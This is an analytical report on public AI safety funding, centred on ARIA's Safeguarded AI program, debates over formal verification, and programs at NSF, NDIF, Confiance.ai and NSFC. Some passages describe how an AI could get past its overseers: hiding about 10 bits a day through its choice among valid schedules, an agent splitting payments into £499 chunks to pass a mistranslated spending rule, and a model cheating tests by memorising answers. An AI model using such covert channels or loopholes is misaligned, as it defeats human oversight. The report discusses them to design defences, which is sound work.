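
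No test can run forever, but a certificate can still settle the question. An AI system proposes the function V(x) = (2/3)^x, where x is the number of batteries. V works like a danger score. It is 1 when the reserve is empty, and each extra battery reduces it by a third. The checker confirms that V is never negative and that its expected value an hour from now equals its value now:

0.6 × (2/3)^(x+1) + 0.4 × (2/3)^(x−1) = (2/3)^x × (0.4 + 0.6) = (2/3)^x

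The score starts at (2/3)^12, or about 0.008, and its average over all possible futures stays there. The score is 1 in every future where the reserve has run out, and it is never below 0. If the reserve ran out in 2 per cent of futures, the average would be at least 0.02. The chance of ever running out is therefore at most about 0.8 per cent, so the controller passes.

Suppose the chargers are older than the engineers believed, and the true probability of a rise is 0.55. The expected score then grows by about 4 per cent an hour, so the argument no longer applies. The correct function is (0.45/0.55)^x, which gives a 9 per cent chance of running out, nearly twelve times the figure the checker accepted. The original proof is still valid, but its model did not match the deployed system. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) lists that match among the conditions for a proof to be meaningful.

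Engineers can guard against error by assuming less. If their model assumes only that the probability of a rise is at least 0.55, the function (9/11)^x works for every probability in that range, even if the probability changes from hour to hour. But the hospital then needs 23 batteries instead of 12 to keep the risk under 1 per cent.

Counting rises and falls would be of limited help, because software would need about 1,000 hours to tell 0.55 from 0.6 with confidence. In the futures where the reserve runs out, it does so after 120 hours on average. Monitoring the reserve itself and calling in the backup when it falls to, say, four batteries would work better, as long as the backup is dependable.

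### Can anyone model an open world?

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the battery problem applies to almost everything people fear from AI. He says that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that any model of the physical world is a rough approximation. Engineers used formal verification on software for the Perseverance rover's 2021 Mars landing, but they proved only that the program would not fail because of its own bugs. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so even perfect software would have left most of the risk in place.

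A specification can include a tolerated probability of harm, as Martinez Suñe replied to Dickson, and Dalrymple's example included one. Dickson's further accusation, that advocates promise failure rates of 0 per cent, is therefore unfair to ARIA.

Dickson's biological example is harder to answer. Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested an AI system that would verify that a proposed DNA sequence's risk stayed below a set limit. Dickson says that predicting precisely what a new virus would do would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells, which are more complicated. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, compared the task to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

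Ammann answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a model can be vague as long as everything it implies is true. For example, to show that a virus cannot infect people, scientists would check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and rule out any combination that could let the virus in. They would not have to predict anyone's symptoms. The method would block some useful gene therapies. Ammann accepts that the full system she has in mind is too hard for now.

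She is right that this is a much smaller problem than simulating a body. But scientists would still need a proven limit on the error in each predicted interaction, which a good prediction doesn't provide by itself. In Ammann's example of a successful simplification, Google DeepMind's engineers modelled the soft rubber of a table-tennis robot's bat with three extra springs. This was good enough for the robot to beat most people, but the engineers had no certified limit on the model's error.

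Vague models can also make a system useless. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do, without guessing how likely each action is, and requiring safety in every case. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour needs about 14 metres to brake. If pedestrians in the model can step off the kerb at any moment, the car can never drive at that speed within 14 metres of one. Engineers could assume that pedestrians behave more sensibly, but then the proof would not cover those who don't.

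A guarantee is easier to defend if it covers a shorter period. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps. With ε at 0.1 per cent, this lower bound is about 98 per cent over 24 steps but only 37 per cent over 1,000. A controller that needs new approval every day therefore requires much less confidence in the model than one that runs for years.

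Ammann also points out that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit, so outsiders can challenge them. That is an advantage over a company's private test results. The strategy works best in fields such as power grids and supply chains, where the science is solid and small disturbances do not grow unpredictably. Dalrymple proposed those fields for TA3.

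### Harms that are hard to define

Even a perfect world model would not define harm. Dickson asks how anyone could prove that a chatbot never misinforms people. Its reply might end up in a political speech or an email to a stranger, and even a genuine photograph can mislead when shown out of context. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and warn that a convenient substitute for "harm" may match people's judgement in ordinary cases but fail once a capable system optimises for it.

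Dalrymple and colleagues' best reply is to specify the behaviour of the whole system rather than each of its parts. Engineers can require that a car does not hit anything, for example, without defining what a pedestrian looks like. They also suggest narrow properties that would be useful on their own, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make listed pathogens. Proving this is much easier than proving that an arbitrary sequence is harmless, but it gives no protection against unlisted pathogens.

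Ammann does not think the approach suits chatbots, because language is too open-ended. This is a large concession, since chatbots and general-purpose assistants are among the leading companies' main products. Yet she says the approach is meant for AI systems that may be unsafe to talk to because they could exploit human psychology. In a comment on her reply, a critic asked how anyone could write a specification against such exploitation, and how much valuable work would remain if these systems were limited to tasks that people can verify.

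One possible solution is to restrict what the AI can communicate. Suppose a system produces a daily delivery schedule, and 1,024 different schedules would all meet the specification. By choosing among them, it could hide 10 bits a day, enough for a message of about 125 characters in 100 days. Ammann proposes requiring proof that the answer is unique as well as correct. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. This would be a strong defence for problems with a single best answer, but it rules out essays, advice and most conversation.

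AI can help people write specifications, but a mistranslation is easy to miss. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents, concludes that translations from ordinary language into formal rules are usually syntactically correct but often have the wrong meaning. For example, a company might want approval for any spending above £500. If the formal rule covers only single payments, an agent could make ten payments of £499 and still pass every check.

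### Can proofs keep up with large networks?

The proofs about the seL4 kernel were far longer than its code. A leading AI model is vastly larger than the kernel and has no readable code, so Dalrymple's plan would look hopeless if engineers had to prove things about the model directly.

The plan offered several ways around this, such as transferring the model's skill at one task to a much smaller network or checking the model's actions one at a time. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote another proposal that Dickson criticised, replied that people should design systems whose safety they can prove. Fisher drew the same lesson from HACMS. A small controller for a power grid could plausibly meet that standard, but a general-purpose model could not without losing much of its usefulness.

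Finding proofs has become much less of an obstacle. Ammann noted that AI systems' success rate on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, had risen from 26 to 63 per cent in a year, and they have improved greatly since. Easier proof-finding is also one reason *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. But the work it describes mostly concerns the software and computers around AI.

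Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but doubted that it would help enough with world models and specifications before it became dangerous itself. He noted that human experts had already spent millions of hours on such models without getting close. Ammann expects AI assistants to speed up this work as they have sped up programming. She may well be right about grids and supply chains, where engineers already have good equations. For human behaviour and much of biology, an assistant would first have to help make scientific discoveries.

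Some researchers think the objection about scale is out of date. *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a keynote at the programming languages conference PLDI, set out to challenge it with methods that certify properties such as secure code generation. The speaker said these methods give stronger guarantees than benchmarks or red-teaming, although that is a lower standard than the one Dalrymple set.

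*Toward Safe LLM Agents* is more cautious. Of the approaches it reviews, only runtime monitoring has a demonstrated record in commercial use, and its guarantees cover only the next step or few steps. None of the approaches is sound, complete, scalable and faithful to the intended meaning while also keeping the agent useful. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, blocking most unsafe actions did not reliably result in the agents finishing the task safely. If an agent is blocked after taking a customer's payment, the customer may be left with neither the money nor the goods. The backup controller is therefore essential to Dalrymple's plan, but outside engineering it is often unclear what a safe backup would be.

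### Is this the machine in the proof?

Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that certificates would help rivals who distrust each other, much as inspections have supported nuclear treaties, because anyone can rerun a proof checker. But Dickson asks how an inspector would know that the machine being inspected matches the one in the proof, with no hidden circuits or altered code. Users of an online chatbot can't see the machine at all. He concludes that such proofs would require continuous physical inspection, which the leading companies are unlikely to allow.

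Ammann proposes combining certificates with cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware, so that a chip could confirm which system it was running without revealing the system's secrets. This might make inspections less intrusive. But rivals would first have to agree to install the hardware, so the plan would need some of the cooperation it is meant to create.

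## Why did ARIA change course, and what has Safeguarded AI produced?

ARIA dropped most of that plan before anyone could test it. On 28 November 2025 the agency announced that it had stopped an £18 million competition to found the institution that would train Safeguarded AI's specialised models. Within six months it had also cancelled its next round of trials in physical industries such as energy, replaced the program's director and shifted towards cybersecurity. Safeguarded AI now funds mathematical tools and teams that use general-purpose AI models to prove software secure.

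| Date | What ARIA did | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Announced the end of the machine-learning competition and moved the money to software tools | £18 million |
| Early 2026 | Cancelled the second phase of applications in physical industries | Not stated |
| Early 2026 | Appointed Nora Ammann as director in place of David Dalrymple, who became technical advisor | None |
| May 2026 | Published a new thesis and invited cybersecurity proposals | £20 million |
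| September 2026 | Opened a further cybersecurity round | £2.5–3.5 million per team |
| By October 2026 | Chose eight cybersecurity projects from the May call | £22 million |

The £18 million and the £22 million together are about two-thirds of the program's £59 million. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026), applicants to the September round were to hear by 30 November, but in early December ARIA still listed only eight projects. ARIA had listed Ammann as the program's director in mid-October, but by early December its list of the program's team no longer included Ammann. ARIA did not name a successor or give a reason.

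### How ARIA stopped the competition

The original plan depended on the machine-learning institution, which ARIA (2025) intended to choose in two phases. Up to five teams of one or two people would first get three and a half months' funding to write a full proposal. One non-profit would then receive the whole £18 million, provided it met unusually strict standards of governance and security.

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that shortly before applications closed, he told ARIA's chief technology officer and Ammann, then the program's technical specialist, that he would probably choose none of the applicants. It had not occurred to him that he could abandon the selection so late. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive when they called him. The application deadline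 in ARIA's *Technical Area 2, Phase 2* (2025) was 1 October, so they probably decided about two months before they announced it.

### Skills that arrived unaided, and a gate nobody had to use

Dalrymple stopped the competition because general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected when he designed the program, not because of the applicants. Every leading model of the previous year had surprised him, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, showed the same trend. The winner would have spent much of its grant teaching models skills that the next commercial model was likely to have anyway.

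Other evidence for this view includes a 2025 benchmark, cited by Ammann, in which ordinary language models had to write programs and prove that the programs met a given specification. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny, a language whose software fills in much of the proof automatically, and on 27 per cent in Lean, where they had to write more of the proof themselves. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, also expected AI to make formal verification mainstream.

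ARIA gave a gloomier reason for cancelling the next phase of applications. It had hoped that companies might not make the most dangerous models openly available, so that people would get the benefits through a gatekeeper instead. According to Ammann, rapid progress has since proved this wrong. A gatekeeper offers little protection if anyone can use a similar model without one, and only one developer needs to release such a model. In the new thesis, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

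These reasons have different implications. If the only change was that models were learning to find proofs unaided, ARIA could have kept its original aim and built the gate more cheaply with a commercial model. But if developers will not put their models behind a gate, better proofs don't help. ARIA said in November 2025 that its conviction in the program's vision was unchanged. That fairly described the decision to stop the competition, but not what the program had become by May 2026.

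### From gating AI to protecting everything else

The new thesis starts from a different problem: AI agents write software much faster than people can check it. The agents are also good at finding flaws. In two weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, 14 of them serious. Another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, found one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Ammann argues that attackers currently have the advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to find them all. A proof can help defenders by removing a whole class of flaws at once.

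She limits this claim to attacks on the code itself. Proofs don't stop criminals who trick an employee into revealing a password, tamper with a supplier's product or exploit a badly configured system. She estimates that attacks on code account for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks, and that a robust defence against them would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year worldwide. The trillion-pound figure is the value of securing practically all software, so it is a poor guide to the value of a handful of verified components.

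ARIA also renumbered the program's parts. TA2 used to mean machine learning and now means applications, while TA1 still means the tools. The program is due to end in late 2027.

### Twenty-two theory projects and one unfinished definition

Ammann's program has funded 22 theory projects, seven of which have closed. Together, they are meant to produce a "dissertation-length definition" of the languages in which people and AI systems would write world models, specifications and certificates. Ammann compares this goal to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, the theory that most business databases are still based on. ARIA does not appear to have published the definition, though the researchers have published papers on parts of the problem.

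One such problem is that proving each part of a system safe does not prove the whole system safe. Suppose two controllers manage neighbouring parts of a grid, with errors x and y. Each controller halves its own error every second, so each is stable by itself. But each also picks up a fifth of its neighbour's error:

new x = 0.5x + 0.2y

new y = 0.5y + 0.2x

The sum of the sizes of the two errors falls each second to at most 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 times its previous value, so it is a Lyapunov function for the whole system and both errors shrink towards zero. If each controller instead picked up three-fifths of its neighbour's error, the factor would be 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. Two equal errors would then grow by 10 per cent a second, even though each controller would still be stable by itself.

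In assume-guarantee reasoning, the engineers of each part state what they assume about its neighbours and what they guarantee in return. Here, each team would assume that no more than a fifth of the other's error gets through. An engineer who later replaces one controller has to recheck only that controller and its connections. Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who each lead one of ARIA's theory projects, applied this approach to Lyapunov functions in an April 2026 paper that Ammann cites. Verifying a national grid piece by piece requires work like this, but engineers can't use it until somebody builds it into software.

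Another project, led by Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham, concerns certificates for systems that involve chance. The certificate for the hospital's batteries limited the probability that something bad would ever happen. Operators also want to know that good things will happen, for example that the reserve will recover after a difficult night. Suppose the hospital has 12 batteries and wants 20. With the same odds as before, the shortfall of 8 shrinks by an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 an hour. That fact is enough for a checker to establish that the reserve will reach 20, after 8 ÷ 0.2 = 40 hours on average. The project aims to find certificates for more complicated requirements of this kind, including requirements that something keep happening.

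### A toolkit still mostly on paper

Ammann thinks today's proof software, which was designed for people, will not suit large numbers of AI agents working in parallel. She wants a database that stores models, requirements and proofs as structured objects and checks each new claim before accepting it. For example, an agent might submit a proof that the load on a power line will never exceed the line's capacity of 80 megawatts. The database would accept the claim only if the proof was valid. If an engineer later lowered the capacity to 70 megawatts, the database would recheck only the claims that depended on it.

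ARIA also wants the toolkit to help people review what the agents produce by showing them hidden assumptions and unusual cases. It has funded social scientists to study how the people affected could help decide which risks are acceptable.

By May 2026 ARIA had committed all its money for tools, but Ammann was still describing the database mainly as a list of desirable features. No integrated toolkit appears to be public yet. People can use CatColab, a related shared workspace from the Topos Institute for building formal models. Ammann lists it as further reading, and it is far from a system in which large numbers of agents prove things about power grids.

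Dalrymple also hopes that AI companies will train their models on the toolkit's problems. A model rewarded for passing ten tests can cheat by memorising the ten answers, but cheating is much harder when the model has to write a proof that covers every case. Training on these problems could bring ARIA closer to the training of leading models than its original plan, which would have kept most of ARIA's machine-learning work secret. But it would do so by making general-purpose models more capable, and the companies would decide what to use them for.

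### Nine teams in search of an application

*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, April 2025) reported that nine teams across Britain were working on the original applications area. ARIA cancelled the second phase of this work but let the teams finish the first, and it considered extensions for a few that had made exceptional progress.

One team, SAILS, works on the supply of medicines. Its leaders run a start-up called HASH. They interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built a library of mathematical models and identified the most promising uses. Ammann reports that they are now working with industrial partners to build and test systems.

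A simple example shows what a guarantee might look like. Suppose a hospital uses at most 120 doses of a drug a week, and an order takes at most four weeks to arrive. Software checks the stock once a week and orders more if it finds 600 doses or fewer. In the worst case, it finds 601 and doesn't order. A week later at least 481 remain, so it places an order, and the hospital uses at most 480 more before the delivery arrives. The hospital never runs out as long as weekly use and delivery time stay within their limits. An AI system could plan deliveries in far more complicated ways, and a checker would only have to confirm that its plan kept enough stock.

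As with the batteries, the hard part is knowing whether the limits are right. The interviews were a sensible use of public money because people who run supply chains know how often a factory closes or a delivery takes five weeks. But none of the nine teams appears to have put an AI controller with a checked guarantee into service, let alone met the original target of showing that it beats current practice.

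### Eight-week sprints with attackers at the end

The eight cybersecurity projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. If a leading developer used a verified container to limit what its agents can access, ARIA would be influencing how developers handle their models, which is rung 3 of the influence ladder.

Under Ammann's call for proposals, teams work in cycles of eight weeks:

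1. For six weeks, the team builds a component and proves that it meets a stated specification.
2. For one week, independent attackers try to break it. They can watch the team's work from the start, and they write a detailed report.
3. For one week, the team studies the report and agrees its next target with ARIA.

One of the call's sample targets is the software that manages a private network. WireGuard, a widely used program, creates encrypted tunnels between computers, and separate control software decides which computers may connect. Suppose a water company allows an engineer's laptop to reach a pump. The team would prove that the permissions are correct when the network starts, and that no single operation, such as adding a device or changing a key, can make them incorrect. The permissions would then stay correct after any sequence of operations, including removing the engineer's access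 when she leaves. But the team would assume that each device's identity is correct, so the proof would not help if someone tricked the company into registering a stranger's laptop.

The format tests the assumptions behind a proof, as DARPA did in HACMS, and lets ARIA raise its targets as AI improves. But ARIA gives the attackers only one week, while HACMS gave them six. In its call, ARIA also expected one group of attackers to deal with three to five teams at once, but it then funded eight projects. AI tools and early access to the designs may make up for some of this.

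ARIA also requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs. If a team has taken no steps to deploy or sell a system within a year of finishing, ARIA can transfer the commercial rights or require an open licence.

The teams were due to start on 1 September 2026, which leaves time for about eight cycles before the work ends in November 2027. The first attacks should have taken place in October, but ARIA does not appear to have published any results.

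### Claude's 180 million lines of proof

On 22 October 2026, before ARIA's first cycle was due to end, Anthropic announced a result much like the one ARIA was looking for. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company's security researchers worked with Theorem, a formal verification company, and had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, the shared pieces of code that programmers use to build other software. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs ran to 180 million lines.

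Writing specifications for 123 libraries by hand would have been a huge job, so the researchers used existing tests. All the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs software on vast numbers of partly random inputs to see whether it crashes. This method, called fuzzing, can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, since there are about 10⁴⁸ different inputs of just 20 bytes. The researchers automatically turned each test into a mathematical claim that the program would finish normally on every input up to a certain size. Claude then searched for a proof, and Rocq, an established proof checker, accepted or rejected it.

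Trying to prove that a program never crashes is also a good way to find bugs that crash it. Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the guarantees cover only 239 entry points into the libraries, with inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Most laptops and servers use other kinds of processor, so the proofs don't directly cover the compiled code they run. A library that never crashes can also still give wrong answers, such as returning a blank page for every file. Claude proved a stronger result for the Linux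 kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, showing that it follows the published standard for the format.

Dalrymple's forecast was right. Within a year of the announcement that the competition was over, Claude, a general-purpose model, was writing proofs on a larger scale than any specialised system could when he designed the program. A new institution with £18 million would have spent its first year trying to keep up with it.

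It also makes part of the new program harder to justify. ARIA set out to test whether AI could make formal verification practical for defending real software, and Anthropic has largely answered that question for an important class of bugs. Anthropic used a proof checker that long predates language models, so the need for a new database is less obvious than it seemed in May. The database might still make such work cheaper, or handle the probabilities and physical equations that Anthropic's proofs did not involve.

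ARIA has more work to do on specifications. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the system. They work for a company that sells this expertise, but others agree. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about the field and thinks AI has made it mainstream, but hearing that a system is formally verified gives him little confidence that it is correct. ARIA's attackers are meant to find what a specification left out, and its work on reviewing assumptions addresses the same weakness. Anthropic avoided much of the problem by borrowing specifications from existing tests, but nobody has such tests for a hospital's drug supply.

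### Good management, or giving up?

Stopping the machine-learning competition was good management. ARIA avoided spending nearly a third of the program's money on skills that companies were about to supply, and it acted on a forecast that soon proved right. Managers under the ARPA model can make such changes but seldom do so this decisively. However, people had already worked on proposals for months, and ARIA could have spared them some of that work by reviewing its assumptions earlier.

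A critic could reply that ARIA cancelled the parts of the program that might have changed how people build and use AI. That work was meant to show that a provably safe AI system could compete with ordinary AI and that businesses would choose it. A verified network manager is useful, but it will not show a grid operator that a safeguarded AI controller works better than the usual kind, or give rival governments a safer alternative to agree on. ARIA has also moved Ammann's program on its website from "Mathematics for Safe AI", where it was still listed in June 2026, to "Trust Everything, Everywhere".

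The critic is right that ARIA changed its aim but may overstate what was lost. ARIA gave up a proposed rule for deploying powerful AI, along with research on training smaller controllers that engineers could verify. It never had a plan to replace the design of leading models. The rule also needed international agreement, which a research agency with £59 million was unlikely to secure.

Cancelling the trials in physical industries is harder to defend. ARIA stopped the machine-learning competition because companies would do the work anyway, and by October 2026 the same was becoming true of proving software secure. AI companies have strong reasons to pay for that, since they write a lot of software and their models are making attacks easier. They have much less reason to pay for a mathematical model of Britain's electricity grid or its supply of medicines, so public money might have made more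 difference there. Ammann still hopes to extend the work to such systems as the tools improve, and has said there might be another call for applications in 2027. But the program is due to finish at the end of that year, so a team that won funding would have only months to build anything.

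## What have civilian agencies and other countries tried?

DARPA and ARIA hire managers who choose a technical goal and steer teams towards it. Most other public funders of AI safety research leave more of that choice to the people they fund. France's Confiance.ai worked on problems that industrial companies brought to it. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), its Chinese counterpart and the UK's AI Security Institute have mainly funded open-ended research. NSF also pays for a shared service, the National Deep Inference Fabric, that lets academics study existing large models. Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, is funding start-ups to invent new kinds of AI, but its aim is to make Europe competitive rather than to make AI safer.

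| Program | Aim | Dates | Money | Does it seek a different design? | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confiance.ai (France) | Trustworthy AI in critical industrial products | 2021–2024 | €45 million | No | More than 60 software components |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (US) | Learning systems with rigorous evidence of safety | Calls in 2023 and 2024, with some grants still running | $20 million planned | Partly, through new training methods and monitors | 11 first-round projects and a research agenda |
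| National Deep Inference Fabric (US) | Access to the insides of large open models | 2024–2028 | $9 million | No | A working service and 32 listed papers |
| Explainable and Generalizable Next-Generation AI Methods (China) | Theory of deep learning, and methods that combine rules with learning | Calls from at least 2022 to 2026 | Up to about 12 million yuan per project | It funds new designs and work on present ones | None that the funder appears to have announced |
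| Next Frontier AI Challenge (Germany) | European companies that can rival the leading developers | 2026–2028 | €125 million | Yes, but not for safety | Ten teams chosen |
| Alignment Project (UK) | AI that reliably acts as people intend | From 2025 | £27 million | It leaves this to applicants | 60 grants |

### A French program with customers from the start

Confiance.ai existed to solve problems like one at Renault. The company had an AI system for checking the welds on vehicle frames and had shown that it could work, but its quality managers were reluctant to use it at stations where an operator did the checking, especially for critical welds. Nine companies, including Renault, Airbus and Thales, founded the program with four research organisations, according to CEA-List's *Confiance.ai Day*, and it grew to nearly fifty partners. *Confiance.ai*, from the trade publication ActuIA, puts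 the budget at €45 million over four years, which makes the program cheaper than DARPA's Explainable AI.

One of its main methods was the assurance case, which IRT Saint Exupéry's *Confiance.AI Project* describes as a systematic way of breaking a property down until engineers can demonstrate each part. For a weld inspector, the top claim might be that the system never passes a dangerous weld. Engineers could split it into four smaller claims:

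- the camera takes a usable picture of every weld;
- the network catches at least 99.9 per cent of the defects in a test set;
- its answer stays the same when the lighting varies within stated limits;
- a monitor sends any unusual picture to the operator.

Each claim needs different evidence. Measurements would support the claim about the camera, while engineers might be able to prove the claim about lighting mathematically. If the factory changes its lamps, the engineers know which claims to recheck. The institute's researchers built the method into Capella, a tool for designing complex systems, so that the safety argument stays connected to the design.

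The weak point is the step from the small claims to the large one. For example, if a new type of defect appeared in a picture that looks ordinary to the monitor, the bad weld would pass even though all four claims were true.

CEA-List says that Renault's weld-inspection system was the first on which partners evaluated the method from end to end. It does not say that the quality managers then agreed to use the system, which would have been the best evidence of success.

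Air Liquide reported a more definite result. Its system for counting bottles made mistakes at night and in rain or snow, so the company used generative AI to clean up the pictures before the network processed them, removing raindrops and snowflakes and making night scenes look like day. Precision rose above 98 per cent without any retraining. Precision usually means the share of detections that are correct, so a system that detected 98 real bottles and two reflections would have a precision of 98 per cent even if it had missed another 50 bottles. There is also no published figure for the old system in the same weather. And the company now depends on another opaque model, which could in principle erase a bottle along with the snow.

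Confiance.ai handled the transition from research to use better than Explainable AI did. When the program ended in September 2024, it left more than 60 software components that its partners had evaluated, including about 30 they had written. A non-profit association launched in 2025 now updates this collection, according to b2match's *European Trustworthy AI Association*. The participating companies had reason to want the tools because they had picked the test problems. The EU's AI Act gives them another reason by requiring evidence about high-risk systems.

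None of this reached the developers of leading models. In 2024 the partners still listed large language models as a subject for future projects. Better weld inspection would make cars safer anyway, so the influence ladder understates what a program like this can achieve.

### Guarantees for machines that learn

NSF's program for safer AI had no such customers. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $10 million a year for two years, in grants of up to $1.5 million. Open Philanthropy, which also supported Bau's work, recommended a $5 million contribution.

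NSF set the ambitious goal that developers of future systems should be able to explain informally why a system is safe to deploy in unpredictable surroundings, and then support that explanation with rigorous evidence. This is a better measure of success than a count of papers because it concerns what developers can do. But NSF had not arranged for any developer to try it, and it let each team define safety for itself.

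NSF also excluded projects that would improve safety mainly by making a system more accurate, which was sensible because companies pay for accuracy anyway. It ruled out research on defending systems against attackers as well, although such defence had been the whole purpose of HACMS. That second exclusion looks worse in hindsight, because when the grant holders met in February 2025, one of their four working groups was about attacks and defences.

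NSF accepted that proving a learned system safe for every possible input might be impossible. It suggested testing on systematically generated cases that are realistic but "appropriately pessimistic". Such tests can support a statistical guarantee, which is weaker than a proof but much easier to get. Suppose a driving system passes 3,000 randomly generated emergencies without a crash. If its true crash rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of such a clean record would be

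0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is lower than that. To support a limit of 1 in a million, they would need about three million clean runs. They would also have to assume that the generated emergencies resemble real ones. If the generator never produces ice, the result says nothing about driving on ice, however many runs they do.

In its first round, NSF spent $10.9 million on 11 projects. Most concern robots, vehicles, power systems and other machines that act in the physical world. A Princeton team, for example, is working on a supervisor that watches a robot continuously and intervenes when necessary. NSF mentions ChatGPT in only one project description, for work at Harvard on checks and fail-safes for generative AI.

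The program's most useful public document came out of its 2025 meeting. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) explains that most of the grant holders came from control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods, so the organisers also invited specialists in machine learning theory and language. The participants could not agree on one definition of safety. For example, a robot that spills water is a nuisance in a laboratory but may cause a fall in a frail person's home. The participants also wanted shared benchmarks or competitions, which would have helped NSF compare its own projects.

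Alur and colleagues argue that governments should fund this research because companies find it hard to make money from safety. The argument is strongest for problems such as household robots meeting unfamiliar obstacles. It is weaker for software security, where Anthropic has itself paid for large-scale proofs. The workshop also had little contact with the companies whose priorities it criticised. Its participant list includes people from IBM and Galois but nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

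NSF has since archived the call. At least one second-round grant runs until September 2027, so the program may still produce more. But nobody has the job of turning the 11 separate projects, plus those from the second round, into something a developer can use, which a DARPA manager would have been expected to attempt.

### A microscope that many researchers can share

In the early 2020s, academics could download large models but often could not afford to run them, a problem that the National Deep Inference Fabric addresses. A model with 405 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 810 gigabytes. High-end research chips held 80 gigabytes each, so a laboratory needed at least eleven of them just to load the model.

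As a result, academics mostly studied small models. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, examined 184 interpretability papers and recorded the most capable open model each used. They measured capability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25 per cent. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6 per cent used only models that scored below 40 per cent, even though much better ones were available. Findings about such weak models may not hold for the models people use at work.

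NSF gave Northeastern University $9 million to fix this, less than DARPA spent on Explainable AI in its cheapest year. David Bau, whose earlier research DARPA helped to fund, leads the project. An experiment on the service has four steps:

1. On an ordinary computer, a researcher writes down a change to the model's internal activity. In the team's example, the change sets three neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B to a value of 10.
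2. The team's software, NNsight, records the change as a short list of operations and the places where they attach to the model. It does not run anything yet.
3. The list goes to a computing centre in Illinois, where the model is already loaded.
4. The service runs the model with the change in place and sends back only the values the researcher asked for.

In this case, the three neurons make the model produce "lie" instead of "truth". This is the same kind of experiment as Bau's on ski resorts, except that it switches neurons on rather than off.

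The cost falls because many people can use one loaded copy of a model. Each researcher's changes affect only their own run. Anthropic had built a similar internal tool, Garçon, but every user needed a separate copy of the model. In the team's tests on models with up to 66 billion weights, loading a model on a researcher's own hardware took steadily longer as its size increased, while the shared service already had it loaded. Sending the experiment over the network added a small delay, but the service was faster overall for models with 3 billion weights or more.

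The service is now open for free to researchers with a US affiliation or collaborator, and anyone can run the software on their own machines. NDIF lists 32 papers as research that used it. The team compiled the list itself and asks for papers that used either the software or the shared computers, so some of the 32 may not have needed the service. The list is still solid evidence of rung 2, use by other researchers, within about two years of the start of the grant.

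The main limitation is that outsiders still cannot study the inner workings of the models most people use. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that companies could offer the same access without revealing their weights, and encourage them to do so. But NDIF's *The Fabric* still describes ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as services that show outsiders only inputs and outputs. Companies have reason to be cautious, since someone who can alter a model's internal activity can also look for ways around its safeguards. The team acknowledges that this danger applies to open models too.

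A shared instrument also has to be maintained. NSF's award runs from May 2024 to April 2028, according to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*. New models need more memory, so the service will fall behind unless somebody pays for new hardware after the award ends.

### Chinese rules and German start-ups

China's National Natural Science Foundation (NSFC) came closest to CLARA's ambition, and did so several years earlier. Its 2022 guide for applicants, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2022年度项目指南*, proposed combining rules with learning so that deep learning would no longer be a "black-box algorithm". It also called for general methods that would work for speech, images and video without large amounts of labelled data. NSFC's 2026 guide has the same aim and also covers scientific applications and theoretical work on why deep learning succeeds.

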